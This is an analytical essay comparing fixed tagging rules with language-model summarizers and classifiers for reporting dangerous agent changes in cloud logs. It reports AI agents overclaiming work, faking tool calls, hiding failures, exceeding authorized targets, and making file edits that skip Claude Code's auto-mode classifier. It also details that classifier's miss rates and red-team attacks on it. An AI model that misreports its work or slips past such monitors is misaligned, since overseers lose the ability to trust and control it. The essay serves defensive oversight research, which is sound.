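When an agent's history no longer fits in its context window, the agent writes itself a summary, drops most of the history and continues from the summary. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, checked whether these handoff summaries stated permissions correctly, using synthetic tasks that each came with a ledger of what the agent was allowed to do.

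In the main set of new tasks, Chu analysed 2,138 summaries by two small open-weight models. Depending on the model, 1.2% to 2.4% of the summaries contained a restriction that the ledger did not support, and 0.1% to 1.3% contained an unsupported authorization. These rates are probably underestimates, because the two AI readers who confirmed the errors saw only summaries that a rule-based filter had flagged.

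Chu cites an OpenAI report of a related problem in two models during training. OpenAI flagged 2.15% of one model's handoff summaries and 0.27% of the other's for instructions to hide failures or to invent missing data without disclosing it.

One of Chu's cases shows that omitting a single event can reverse a summary's meaning. Ben Mehta approved renaming a folder at step 1 and withdrew his approval at step 3. The agent's summary mentioned the approval and a condition attached to it, but not the withdrawal. Chu restarted the agent from that summary four times, and it renamed the folder in two of the runs. When neutral filler replaced the false approval, the agent never renamed the folder.

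Across two sets of such cases, the filler reduced unauthorized actions from 24 to 7 out of 120 runs, although Chu decided to pool the two sets only after seeing the results. A later set showed a smaller drop, from 17 to 11 out of 48, which was not statistically significant. If a platform logs approvals and withdrawals as change records, a rule that tags both would show the reader both, much as the CIS filter matches both attaching and detaching a policy.

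The failure rates in these studies run from 0.1% to 80% or more, largely because the researchers divided by different totals. Gong and colleagues and Chu divided by all descriptions or summaries, most of which had nothing dangerous to leave out. Judging a report by the same standard as a tagger requires its recall, the share of dangerous actions that it mentions. Yang and colleagues come closest to measuring recall because they counted only the trials in which the planted code ran, but they tested only one kind of incident.

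### What a fixed rule offers instead

The fourth premise is that fixed rules are predictable, easy to inspect and unaffected by wording. A deterministic tagger gives the same input the same tag every time, whereas a single model's reports can vary from run to run. In the overclaiming study, Claude Opus 5 left files unread in 61 of its 100 runs. It admitted this in 25 of them and claimed a full review in the other 36. An honest report on one run is therefore weak evidence that the next report will be honest.

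This also makes a rule much easier to test. One harmless trial change is enough to check a rule, but a summarizer needs many trials because it may include a change on one run and omit the same change on the next. Even if it includes a planted permission grant in all 300 of 300 test runs, its true omission rate could still be as high as 3/300, or 1%, at 95% confidence, by a standard statistical rule of thumb. The engineer would need to repeat the trials whenever the company switched models, and the result might not hold for logs much longer than those tested.

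People can also read a rule before anything goes wrong. If a list lacks "DeleteSnapshot", anyone who knows the platform can notice that it's missing and add it. People can read a summarizer's instructions too, but they can't tell from them which changes it will omit.

Vague wording in those instructions can cause errors in the summaries. In Chu's experiments, the agent's instructions originally included the sentence "Some actions need approval." When Chu replaced it with a sentence saying that only actions named in the rules or in the user's request need approval, the share of summaries with an unsupported restriction fell from 1.8% to 0.3% on new tasks.

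The wording of the material a model reads can also affect its judgment. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* describes a program that was trained to simulate an agent's environment and learned to add assurances of success to its output. The assurances raised its scores from a model acting as judge, but the simulation became no more accurate. In another test that the paper cites, however, persuasive answers with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons judged by a version of GPT-4. A rule that matches "DeleteSnapshot" avoids the problem because the platform supplies the operation's name and the agent cannot rephrase it.

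Fixed rules can still be inaccurate. Gong and colleagues used a fixed rule as their score, and it missed almost half of the clear mismatches in their labelled sample. Chu's filter, also a fixed rule, flagged 289 summaries for unsupported authorizations, of which the readers confirmed 39. Both rules had to interpret prose, whereas a tagger that reads the fields of a change record mostly does not. In the module-shadowing experiment, a simple check based on the marker file alone agreed with the full audit in 89 of 90 trials, although the check's designers knew exactly what to look for.

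### Would an independent summarizer omit less?

The main objection to this argument is that nearly all the evidence concerns agents describing their own work. A company can instead give the system records to a separate model that only summarizes them, and that model may omit less.

There are good reasons to think that a separate summarizer, if told to look for dangerous changes, might mention many of them. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* suggests that training may reward agents for appearing to finish a task. A separate summarizer has no unfinished task of its own to report on. Coding agents also found flaws in their own code when asked to review it, which shows that a model can fail to mention something it is able to find.

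The summarizer has to read the platform's log, though, rather than the agent's account. The overclaiming study notes that Anthropic has acknowledged Opus 5 can pass on claims from subagents (helper agents that it directs) without verifying them. The study also cites an incident in which OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts from that incident. Even a summarizer independent of the agents would have read their fabrications if it had worked from those transcripts.

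Tests of separate models as checkers give mixed results. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* examined 435 reports from real programming sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. The researchers then gave GPT-6 Astra the reports and the records of the work. It caught 59.7% of the unfaithful claims when simply asked to find any, and 87.0% when also given a procedure based on the kinds of error that agents commonly make. With the procedure, 90.9% of its alarms were correct.

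A second model can catch most false claims in a report, especially with a good description of what to look for. But checking for false claims won't reveal a firewall change that the report never mentions, because the report makes no claim about it.

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, came closer to testing for omissions. They took 100 real programming sessions in which a user had objected to something the agent did, such as a cleanup step that would have deleted saved data. They cut off each session just before the objection and asked eight models to identify the decisions the user ought to check. Given the raw session record, the models pointed to at least one correct piece of evidence for the disputed decision in 34% to 55% of cases.

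Longer records made the task harder. For three of the models, the average fell from 66.7% in the shortest third of the sessions to 42.2% in the longest third. The models did slightly better (37% to 61%) when a program first followed fixed steps to group related actions in the record. *From Alerts to Intelligence* (2025), a study of models that look for attacks in computer logs, also warns that many harmless events can distract a model from the ones that matter.

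These figures don't measure how often a summarizer omits dangerous changes. The models were looking for whatever the user later objected to, which was often a programming issue rather than a security one. They also read the agent's session rather than a platform's audit log, where a snapshot deletion is clearly labeled. The results do show that an independent model can still miss what a person would have wanted to see.

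### The missing test

Several research groups have built summarizers for change records or logs, but their evaluations did not measure what the summaries left out. *LLM-Augmented Release Intelligence* (2026) describes a system that summarizes the changes moving through a company's software deployment pipeline. The system uses a fixed filter and requires certain sections in every summary, so it is similar in design to a report governed by must-report rules. Its developers state that they did not run a controlled study of accuracy or completeness, and that the labelled examples needed for one don't yet exist.

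*SmartNote* (2025) uses a model to write release notes, the lists of changes that accompany a new version of a program. People rated those notes for completeness, but release notes are meant to be selective. The paper cites earlier work that found most release notes list only 6% to 26% of the issues a release addresses. A high completeness rating therefore doesn't show that the notes include every dangerous change.

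In security, *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) tests how well models analyze attacks using audit logs, but it does not test their summaries. In one step of *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), a model condenses long analyses of logs, one segment at a time. The researchers graded the final answers to questions about the incident, so an omission in the condensed text would count only if it led to a wrong answer.

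*LLM4Log* (Ma, Yang and Chen, 2026) reviews 145 papers on log analysis with language models, collected up to November 2025. The studies of log summaries it describes evaluated them by word overlap with a reference text, general accuracy scores or human ratings. Ma and colleagues warn that word overlap only partly reflects how useful a summary is during an incident, and they call for better tests of whether summaries are faithful to the logs.

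As of December 2026, no published test appears to measure how often an independent summarizer leaves a dangerous change out of a summary of change records. Researchers could easily design one by planting known permission grants and deletions in long logs, having a model summarize the logs, and counting how many of the planted changes appear in the summaries. In medicine, where this work is further ahead, Bridget Lin (2026) notes in *OmitEHR* that evaluations of model-written summaries of patient records now find omission to be the most common failure, and describes a program that detects it.

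### What the argument supports with an independent summarizer

The third premise is plausible for an independent summarizer but unquantified. The first, second and fourth premises don't depend on who writes the summary. Even if a summarizer omitted very little, a company would need repeated trials to establish this, whereas it could check each rule directly.

These premises justify reporting every listed change, whether or not the summarizer rates it as important, but they are not a reason to leave out unlisted changes, which may also be unsafe. In the invented run, a summarizer that detected the cut in backup retention should have been free to report it.

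The value of even this narrower conclusion depends on how often summarizers omit dangerous changes, and that figure is missing. The tagger in the invented run printed 36 needless lines alongside 4 dangerous changes, or 9 for each dangerous change. At five seconds a line, that is 45 seconds of extra reading per dangerous change. If a summarizer omitted one dangerous change in six, as the reviewing agents did with defects they had the evidence to find, the rules would catch one omitted change for every four and a half minutes of extra reading. If it omitted one in a hundred, catching each would take 75 minutes, which is still worthwhile when the change deletes a production backup. At one in a thousand, it would take twelve and a half hours, and a company might reasonably keep the rules for production systems and drop them for test environments.

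## The case for letting a language model judge what matters

In the invented run, the rules missed the cut in backup retention from 7 days to 0. The same cut would be sensible on a database the company was about to retire, and the change record would look the same. People who would let a language model choose what to report think this is typical. They argue that the danger of a change depends on its circumstances, so a rule based only on the record will either miss dangerous changes or tag many harmless ones.

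One of these circumstances is what the user asked for. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case at the company where someone asked Claude for read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. A rule on permission grants would tag both a read-only grant and an administrative one, but a model that had read the request could identify the administrative grant as wrong and explain why.

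How much a change matters also depends on the environment and on the agent's other changes. Anthropic points out that a push, an upload of code to a shared repository, can be routine if the repository is private or a leak if it is public. Deleting a snapshot is less worrying if the agent copied it elsewhere a minute earlier, and more worrying if the agent had just switched off automatic backups. Someone could write a rule for each such pair of changes, but a platform with 200 kinds of change has 19,900 pairs.

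A model might also flag a kind of change that nobody put on a list. In the module-shadowing experiment, agents usually noticed that something looked risky, although nobody had told them what to look for.

Rules can use some context, such as the inventory lookup that separates production from testing. But somebody has to decide in advance which facts a rule needs and store them where a program can find them. The user's request is ordinary prose, and its wording matters a great deal. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested three coding agents on 69 families of operations tasks. Within a family, the environment and the correct action stayed the same, while the instructions varied in how clearly they stated the intent and the target and in how much the action could affect. Depending on the agent and model, 55.8% to 67.8% of runs overstepped at least one boundary, and vague targets made the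 agents' actions much worse. When an agent guesses which volume to delete, the change record looks the same as if the user had named the volume.

This argument works only if the model ranks information roughly as the reader would and correctly interprets the circumstances of a change.

### What models keep as summaries shrink

*Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how models rank information by having them summarize texts in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words. If a model drops the least important points first, the points left in its shortest summaries are the ones it ranks highest. Thirteen models, including versions of Llama, Mistral and GPT-4o, summarized 200 clinical trial abstracts, 185 related-work sections from computational linguistics papers and 106 discussion sections from astrophysics papers. Only the models that could process long texts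 also summarized 90 meeting transcripts.

For each kind of text, the researchers drew up between 10 and 21 questions that a summary might answer, such as which condition a trial treated. They broke the full text's answer into single claims and scored each summary on each question:

score = claims in the answer that the summary supports ÷ all claims in the answer

The models had a clear order of priority. For the trial abstracts, the focus of the study and the condition appeared even in 10-word summaries, while the study design and statistical significance mostly appeared at 100 words or more. This order hardly changed between runs, with a correlation of 0.98, where 1 means an identical ranking. Different models also tended to agree with each other, whether or not they came from the same company.

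Agreement on individual claims was lower. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, repeated runs of one model scored about 0.80 for the trial abstracts and about 0.75 for the other texts. A summarizer could therefore give permission grants the same priority every night but vary in which ones it mentions.

The study offers some evidence that models don't drop whatever is unusual. Only 26% of the trial abstracts mentioned adverse effects, yet the topic kept a steady place in the summaries of those that did. But a single permission grant among 4,000 change records is rare within one document rather than across documents, which is probably a harder case.

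The models' summaries agreed weakly with experts' ratings of what matters. Eighteen experts rated the importance of each question from 1 to 5, and the average correlation between their ratings and the summaries was 0.24, compared with 0.22 for a baseline that picked text at random. In one example, all three physicians gave statistically significant results a 5, while the score from the model's summaries was 2.5 on the same scale.

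When the researchers asked the models to rate the questions directly, the ratings came somewhat closer to the experts', with an average correlation of 0.32 and a best of 0.53 for GPT-4o. But the correlation between the models' ratings and their own summaries was only 0.33. So a model might rate permission grants as very important when asked and still leave them out of its summary.

Part of the gap reflects disagreement among the experts, whose ratings correlated at 0.60 for meetings but only 0.16 for astrophysics. The models also date from 2023 and 2024, and nobody told them what a particular reader needed. Newer models might do better, though the study's evidence is mixed. GPT-4o's ratings were much closer to the experts' than those of OLMo, a small open model (0.53 against 0.16), but its summaries were no closer (0.25 against 0.26). It may therefore be better to ask a model to rate each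 change separately than to rely on what it includes in a summary.

### Learning from what people chose to write

OmitEHR, the program that looks for omissions in medical summaries, learns what matters from clinicians' past decisions about what to include. Bridget Lin and her colleagues collected the records of 5,000 hospital admissions, each with the notes staff wrote during the stay and a clinician's summary of it. GPT-5-mini labelled each of the 2.9 million sentences in the notes by whether the clinician's summary stated it, reflected it indirectly or left it out. A smaller model then learned to predict which sentences a clinician would include.

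OmitEHR separates deciding whether a point is important from checking whether the summary includes it. For a new summary written by a language model, it ranks every sentence in the notes by salience and keeps the top 100. A language model then checks which of these are missing from the summary. This check takes about the same amount of computation however long the notes are, which would be useful for a log with thousands of records.

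Given one sentence that belongs in the summary and one that doesn't, OmitEHR ranks the right one higher 82.8% of the time, compared with 80.6% for GPT-5-mini when prompted to judge importance itself. That difference is small, and the test's answers came from GPT-5-mini's labels, which agreed only moderately with clinicians. In a more informative blinded review, two clinicians looked at summaries of 25 admissions written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, with ten suspected omissions per summary from each method.

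| Suspected omissions, out of 250 | OmitEHR | GPT-5-mini judging importance |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed by at least one clinician | 141 | 83 |
| Confirmed by both clinicians | 71 | 17 |

The 71 omissions that both clinicians confirmed average nearly three per summary, so a capable model left out several points that matter to doctors. The model that learned from clinicians' choices was also better at finding them than a model relying on its general judgment of importance. Lin did not measure recall, because the clinicians would have had to read about 580 sentences per admission.

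Training a model to pick out what matters in change records would require thousands of summaries that people had written from logs, and few companies are likely to have them. Dangerous changes are also rare, so even a large collection would contain few examples, and none involving a backup feature that the cloud host introduced last month. The model might generalize from similar features, but it has much the same weakness as a fixed list when a feature is new.

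### How Claude Code's auto mode judges actions

The closest large test of models judging dangerous actions comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. By default, it used to ask the user before running a command or changing a file, and users approved 93% of these requests. *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced a mode, at first as a research preview, in which a model makes these decisions.

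Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes which of the agent's actions a language model checks. Read-only tools run without a check, and so do edits to files inside the project folder, because a person can review those edits later in the version history. Everything else, including shell commands and requests to outside services, goes to a classifier, which at the time was the model Sonnet 4.6. The classifier compares each action with more than twenty written rules, such as those against mass deletion of cloud storage or disabling logs, and considers whether the user authorized it.

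The classifier has two stages. The first answers yes or no without any reasoning and is instructed to block when in doubt. The second runs only if the first flags the action. It rereads the same material and reasons step by step before deciding, so it can clear false alarms but can't catch actions that the first stage wrongly allowed.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, on 52 real "overeager" actions in which Claude went beyond what the user wanted, and on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

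| | False positives, 10,000 real calls | Misses, 52 overeager actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed most of the false alarms but more than doubled the misses. If the same rates held for the 3,995 harmless changes in the invented run, the first stage alone would flag about 340 of them and both stages together about 16. The 17% miss rate for overeager actions is uncertain because it is based on only 52 actions, about 9 of which were missed. The true rate could be roughly 9% to 30%.

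The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's own prose, so the agent can't use that prose to persuade it to approve an action. It also doesn't see tool output, because a web page or file might contain hostile instructions. Anthropic also tried a version that saw only the actions. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Including the user's messages reduced these false alarms, consistent with the case for context, but it also made the classifier more likely to let a dangerous action through.

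Apollo Research, an AI safety company, later spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier other kinds of context, such as whether a repository is public and whether it holds unsaved work. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On a set that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. These attacks are artificial and more malicious than Claude's ordinary mistakes, so 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in everyday use. Auto mode also did far better than people in Anthropic's study with 1,053 paid testers.

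Auto mode provides less evidence about whether a model can spot a kind of danger that nobody has listed. The classifier works from written rules. Anthropic's documentation from late November 2026 names more than 40 kinds of action that it blocks by default, including permission grants, writes to password stores and changes to internet address records, and several were added in recent versions. A few are broad, such as deleting any resource holding data that Claude didn't create and the user didn't name, but the results mostly measure how well a model applies a list in context.

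### Ambiguous requests: the April 2026 test

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave auto mode a much harder test. They used the April 2026 version, with Sonnet 4.6 as the agent. Anthropic has since made Sonnet 5 the default classifier, so the results describe an older version.

The test had 128 requests of four kinds: deleting old code branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. The requests ranged from exact ("cancel the stale job job-dev-4812-a") to vague ("my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention"). They also varied in how many targets the wording might cover and in whether a mistake would affect a low-impact or high-impact environment. For each request, a fixed policy determined which targets the user had authorized. The agent had to leave alone colleagues' jobs and files with very similar names.

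The agent attempted 253 changes. Another Claude model judged 142 of them unsafe under the policy, and a person who rechecked 50 of its verdicts agreed with 44. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 unsafe changes (81.0%) and blocked 22 of the 111 safe ones. The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode on, compared with 29.7% with no checks.

Ji and colleagues warn against comparing the 81% with Anthropic's 17%, because Anthropic collected mistakes from ordinary work, while this test deliberately put authorized and unauthorized targets side by side. But the test's requests resemble those used to argue that context matters. A model's judgment would be most useful for telling whether a routine-looking deletion hit the right job, since nobody needs it to see that wiping a whole disk is dangerous. Auto mode usually failed to judge these routine-looking deletions correctly.

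The classifier missed 94.4% of unsafe actions when the request named a single target and 77.6% when it covered a wide range. The margins of error overlap, and the mix of tasks explains part of the difference, but Ji and colleagues suspect that the classifier treated large batches as risky and a single precise deletion of the wrong thing as routine. In the high-impact environments, it became more cautious but not much more accurate. Misses fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, while the share of safe changes it blocked rose from 9.2% to 34.8%.

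### Misses of judgment and misses of visibility

Some of the actions counted as the classifier's misses were never sent to it. Of the 253 changes, 93 (36.8%) were edits to files in the project folder, which auto mode allows without a check.

| How the agent made the change | Unsafe changes | Allowed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the classifier | 91 | 64 | 70.3% |
| By file edits that skipped the classifier | 51 | 51 | 100% |
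| All | 142 | 115 | 81.0% |

Of the 115 misses, the classifier misjudged 64 and never saw the other 51, which were file edits. If it had seen those edits and missed them at the same rate as the rest, the total miss rate would have fallen only from 81% to about 70%. Even if it had caught them all, the rate would still have been 45%.

The agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting stored files, so it opened the file that listed them and removed the entries. It wasn't trying to evade the check. In the test environment, this counted as deleting the files. On a real cloud platform, editing a local list usually wouldn't delete anything, so the test may exaggerate this gap. The gap does exist wherever a file in the project controls a live system, as many configuration files do. Auto mode still doesn't check most edits in the project folder, although according to Anthropic's documentation,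 the classifier now checks some risky configuration changes when the agent commits or pushes them.

A command can also hide its effects. `make clean` runs whatever instructions a project keeps under the name "clean", which may delete some temporary files or the entire source code. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command like this one destroys a file. They ran auto mode with an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, as the classifier, so their figures don't show how Anthropic's own classifier would do. The hidden harm occurred in 62.7% of the tasks. When they replaced the classifier with a check that runs each command in a sealed copy of the system and shows the same OpenAI model what changed, that rate fell to 6.9%.

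Seeing a command's effects helped the model prevent harm more than seeing the whole conversation did. Harm occurred in 44.1% of the tasks when the model saw only the command. It occurred in 17.6% when the model saw the whole conversation, but the model then also blocked most of the harmless copies of these tasks. When the model saw the command and its effects, harm occurred in 1 of 102 tasks. When it saw the conversation as well, harm occurred in 8. That difference is small and comes from single runs, but it fits with Anthropic's finding that a request can supply excuses as well as context.

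These results are encouraging for a model that reviews changes after they happen. The platform's log records that three tables were deleted, whatever command the agent used. A summarizer working from that log would avoid many of the visibility misses, as long as the log covers the system that changed. A cloud host's log, for example, might have no entry for an edit to a configuration file on a server.

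However, the summarizer may no longer have the original request. Anthropic warns that auto mode may lose an instruction such as "don't push" when the agent condenses its history, and it recommends a fixed rule "for a hard guarantee". An agent that works overnight condenses its history many times before its work is reported. The company would have to store the original request, with any later approvals and limits, and give it to the summarizer along with the log.

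### Being allowed and being worth reporting

Auto mode decides whether an action may go ahead, which depends heavily on whether the user consented to it. A report has a different purpose, and may need to include actions the user consented to. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete all snapshots older than 90 days, and the agent deletes exactly those. Auto mode would be right to allow this, but the report should still list the deleted snapshots, because the user may have forgotten that one of them was the only copy of last year's accounts.

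The person who gave the agent its task may also not be the person who needs to know what it did. In the Australian Signals Directorate's example, a malicious insider asks the agent to clean up the firewall logs. A model that checks only whether the agent did what it was told would find nothing wrong.

This difference makes auto mode's miss rates a poor guide to how a summarizer would perform. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. One user had said "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the classifier took this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the project's shared history. A summarizer could report the force-push without deciding whether the user had agreed to it, so it might have reported many of the actions that the classifier missed.

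The low false positive rate wouldn't carry over to reporting either. The rate is low partly because auto mode allows what users have clearly requested, and readers want to hear about some of those changes. In the April test, it blocked 13 service restarts that the user had authorized. Those blocks were errors for a permission system, but readers of a report often want to know about a restart in production.

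Reporting also leaves part of the judgment to the reader. If the agent deletes a branch belonging to a colleague with a similar name, the model may not detect the mistake, but the colleague will when they see the branch named in the report. A rule that listed every deletion, cancellation and restart in the April test would have shown a reader most of the 142 unsafe changes, with no need to assess their safety first. It would also have listed most of the 111 safe ones, and a real log has far more harmless changes than that.

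In another respect, the summarizer has the harder job. Auto mode judges one action at a time, while a summarizer with 20 lines for 4,000 records has to rank them and can leave out a serious change because others look worse. A model that judged every record separately, as auto mode does, would avoid this problem, but it would have to make 4,000 judgments for a single report.

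## How much of the range of dangerous changes rules can cover

The tagger in the invented run caught four of the five dangerous changes. Working out its recall was easy, because whoever invents a run also decides which changes in it are dangerous. Nobody has such a list for a real log. A company can still learn a good deal about its rules by looking at why they miss things, and there are four main reasons:

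- Twins differ only in purpose. One agent reads a stored password to debug a failing service, and a hijacked agent runs the same command to steal it.
- Hidden effects don't appear in the command. `./tool` deploys a project, as the user asked, but the program also overwrites a source file.
- Unlisted operations have no rule yet. A rule for "DeleteSnapshot" doesn't match "DeleteDBInstanceAutomatedBackup", which, according to AWS's *DeleteDBInstanceAutomatedBackup*, is a separate operation that deletes a database's automated backups.
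- Ordinary settings can have grave results. Most uses of "ModifyDBInstance" are harmless, but one of the settings it controls can wipe out a database's backups.

Better rules can fix many misses of the last two kinds. Twins and hidden effects are harder to catch, because the text the rule checks may not contain the fact that makes the action dangerous.

### Settings that do more than their names suggest

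In the invented run, the agent destroyed a week of backups by changing the retention period from 7 days to 0. AWS's *Backup retention period* gives a range of 0 to 35 days for a single database and explains that 0 disables automated backups. According to AWS's *Deleting retained automated backups* (2025), disabling them also deletes all the automated backups the database already has. Switching them back on doesn't recover the old ones. A reader who knows only that 0 disables automated backups could easily think the change just stops new ones.

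The same page strongly discourages disabling backups but mentions loading large amounts of data as a reason to disable them temporarily. An agent moving an order system to a new database version may be loading that much data, so it could follow the documentation and still delete the only copies.

A report is more useful if the reader sees it before the change takes effect. AWS makes this change during the next maintenance window unless the request asks for it to apply immediately. If the window is two days away, a reader who sees the change tonight can set the value back to 7 before anything is lost. If the agent asked for immediate effect, the old backups are gone and the reader can only make a new one. The must-report line should therefore include the request field that controls this timing.

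A rule can catch this change if it reads the value as well as the operation's name. *Terraform Backup Retention Period Zero*, from the security company Fluid Attacks, describes a rule that checks the configuration files Terraform uses to set up cloud systems. It reports any database whose retention period is explicitly 0. The same test on change records would have tagged the cut in the invented run. If the tagger also has the old value, it can tag a reduction from 35 days to 1, which leaves backups on but removes most of the protection.

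Fluid Attacks' rule accepts a file that leaves backup retention at its default, which is sensible because Amazon's defaults are one day or seven. Other defaults are less safe. GitLab's *Turn off delete_automated_backups on RDS instances* notes that when Terraform deletes a database, it also deletes the automated backups unless that setting is turned off. A configuration file that never mentions backups can therefore cause them to be deleted, and a rule that looks for a dangerous value in the file will find nothing.

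### Two outages that began with small changes

Whoever writes a value rule must know which values are dangerous. Two large outages in 2025 show how hard this can be to know in advance. As far as the companies' reports show, people and ordinary automation made the changes that led to these outages, but an agent with the same access could make such changes too.

On 18 November 2025, visitors to many websites that use Cloudflare's network saw error pages. In *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, Prince (2025) traced the failure to a change in database permissions at 11:05 UTC. Database users already had implicit access to some underlying tables, and the change made that access explicit as part of work to control permissions more finely. It also made the tables visible to a query that built a configuration file for Cloudflare's bot detector. The query didn't specify a database, so it began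 to return duplicate rows. These pushed the file past the 200-entry limit in the software that read it, and the software failed across the network. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and the last services recovered at 17:06.

A must-report rule on permission grants would have tagged this change if the tagger collected the database's records. But the line in the report would have looked reassuring, because users were gaining explicit access to tables they could already use. The report would probably have helped more with diagnosis than with prevention. Cloudflare's engineers started investigating at 11:32, suspected an attack at first, and were working on replacing the faulty file by 13:37. A list of recent permission changes would have shown them one made 23 minutes before the first customer errors, but they would still have had to connect it to the bot detector.

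Google's outage of 12 June 2025 started with a change that few people would have put on a must-report list. Google (2025) first attributed it to an invalid automatic update to quotas, the limits on how much customers may use. The outage lasted about three hours and affected dozens of cloud products, plus Gmail, Google Drive and Google Meet. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from a company whose checkout the outage disrupted, reproduces Google's full report. On 29 May, Google had released a new quota check that couldn't handle blank fields. The faulty code didn't run until 12 June, when a policy with unintended blank fields was inserted. Google's systems copied the policy around the world within seconds, and the program that checks incoming requests crashed repeatedly in every region.

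The blank fields and the new code were dangerous in combination. In early May, the same blanks could not have caused this crash because Google had not yet released that code. Someone writing a rule about quota policies then would have had no reason to treat a blank as an emergency.

A more general rule might have caught it. Such a rule could tag suspicious values in every operation, whatever the setting is called, such as a zero, "everyone", "never expires", "disabled", or a blank where there should be a number. Writing it would require no knowledge of quotas or bot detectors, but it would also tag many harmless changes, since many settings are properly zero or blank.

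Even a perfect rule would have helped Google little, because its engineers were working on the incident within two minutes and had found the cause within ten, long before anyone would have read a summary. The retention cut is different because everything keeps working afterwards. If a company can write value rules for only some settings, it should start with those where a mistake causes damage without an obvious failure.

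### What extra rules achieved

The obvious response to poor coverage is to write more rules. Yang tested this in June 2026 for AgentTrust v2, which combines the earlier version's rules with a language model. He started with the 170 standard rules and added a pack covering cloud platforms, Kubernetes (which runs programs across many machines) and the automated pipelines that build and release software. He wrote the pack using one set of examples and tested it on 189 other actions. A second person labelled these actions without seeing the original labels, and the two sets agreed well (0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement).

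| Type of action | Accuracy, standard rules | Accuracy with added rules |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud identity and secrets | 40% | 70% |
| Outgoing network traffic | 52% | 65% |
| Release pipelines and infrastructure | 36% | 48% |
| Files and configuration | 50% | 58% |
| Programs that persist on a machine | 73% | 77% |
| Monitoring, and harmless actions that look risky | 59% | 59% |
| Installing software packages | 50% | 50% |
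| Data and databases | 29% | 29% |
| All 189 actions | 48% | 56% |

The pack helped most with cloud identity and secrets, where a dangerous action often contains a recognizable name such as "create-access-key". Across the whole test, the share of dangerous actions the rules missed fell from 52.9% to 33.3%, and the false positive rate stayed at 22.4%.

Yang concludes that rules cannot cover the three unchanged types, because harmful actions of these types differ from harmless ones only in intent. Without rules, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 judged between 78% and 86% of the same actions correctly.

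Yang's results support a weaker conclusion. The rule pack covered cloud platforms, Kubernetes and pipelines, so it may have contained few rules that could match a database query or a package installation. The constant false positive rate also suggests that he avoided patterns that would match harmless actions. That is good practice for a system that interrupts people, but it means the test didn't try tagging both a dangerous action and its harmless twin. Yang also classes outgoing traffic and pipelines as intent-dependent, yet the new rules improved accuracy on them by 13 and 12 points, so the line between types that rules can and can't help with isn't clear. The 189 actions average about 24 for each of the eight types, so one action can move a type's accuracy by around four points.

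The figures are somewhat pessimistic for reporting, because Yang counts a dangerous action as missed if the rules only issue a warning, and any warning would be enough to put the action in a report. A tagger with the same rules and information would therefore miss at most 33.3% of these dangerous actions.

Perhaps most worrying, the standard rules missed 52.9% of dangerous actions in the new, unfamiliar test cases, compared with only 6.1% in 630 older ones. Anyone who had measured coverage on the older cases alone would have thought it nearly complete.

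Liu and colleagues found a similar drop with CARE, the checker that scores typed commands. In their main test, CARE caught 75.9% of 220 dangerous commands. Its F1, a score out of 100 that combines recall and precision, was 85.6, compared with 73.1 for a language model working alone. They also tested CARE on unfamiliar programs, using a public catalogue of ordinary programs that attackers can misuse. They drew rules from some of the programs and tested CARE on 69 entries for the others. There, CARE's F1 was 68.9, compared with 83.6 for the language model.

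The two tests had different proportions of harmless commands, so the scores are best compared within each test, not between them. Still, one would expect this reversal if rules work well on listed operations and poorly on unlisted ones. It supports the cautious default for cloud logs, where a tagger marks every operation that nobody has classified yet.

On a collection of published attack scripts, a simpler set of 22 basic text patterns scored higher than CARE, 81.5 to 66.3, because the scripts were full of stock destructive commands. The same patterns caught only 17.3% of dangerous commands in the main test. A rule set's coverage depends on which dangerous actions the testers collected, so no single figure describes it.

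### Twins cost less in a report than in a block

Suppose a run contains 32 permission grants that a rule can't distinguish, and 2 of them are harmful. A blocking rule must either stop all 32, including 30 that people need, or let both harmful grants through. A must-report rule can tag all 32, which gives 100% recall and about 6% precision. At five seconds a line, the reader spends less than three minutes on them.

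This makes Yang's argument much less damaging to must-report rules than to blocking rules. Yang argues that any pattern broad enough to catch an attack will also catch harmless actions that look the same. In a report, those extra matches are acceptable as long as there aren't too many. Permission grants and backup deletions are usually rare enough. Reads of stored passwords may not be, because some services read them every time they start, and thousands of such lines would make everything else hard to find.

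Tagging both twins also helps only if the reader can tell them apart. Yang gives five pairs of actions, and what separates them varies from pair to pair:

- An agent sends anonymous usage figures to the team's monitoring service, or sends cloud passwords to an attacker's server. The destination and the contents differ.
- An agent uploads a finished program to the company's approved storage, or uploads stolen secrets to the same storage. Only the contents and the exact path differ.
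- A database query fetches 100 rows to answer a question, or copies a table of users to a program outside the database. The amount of data and its destination differ.
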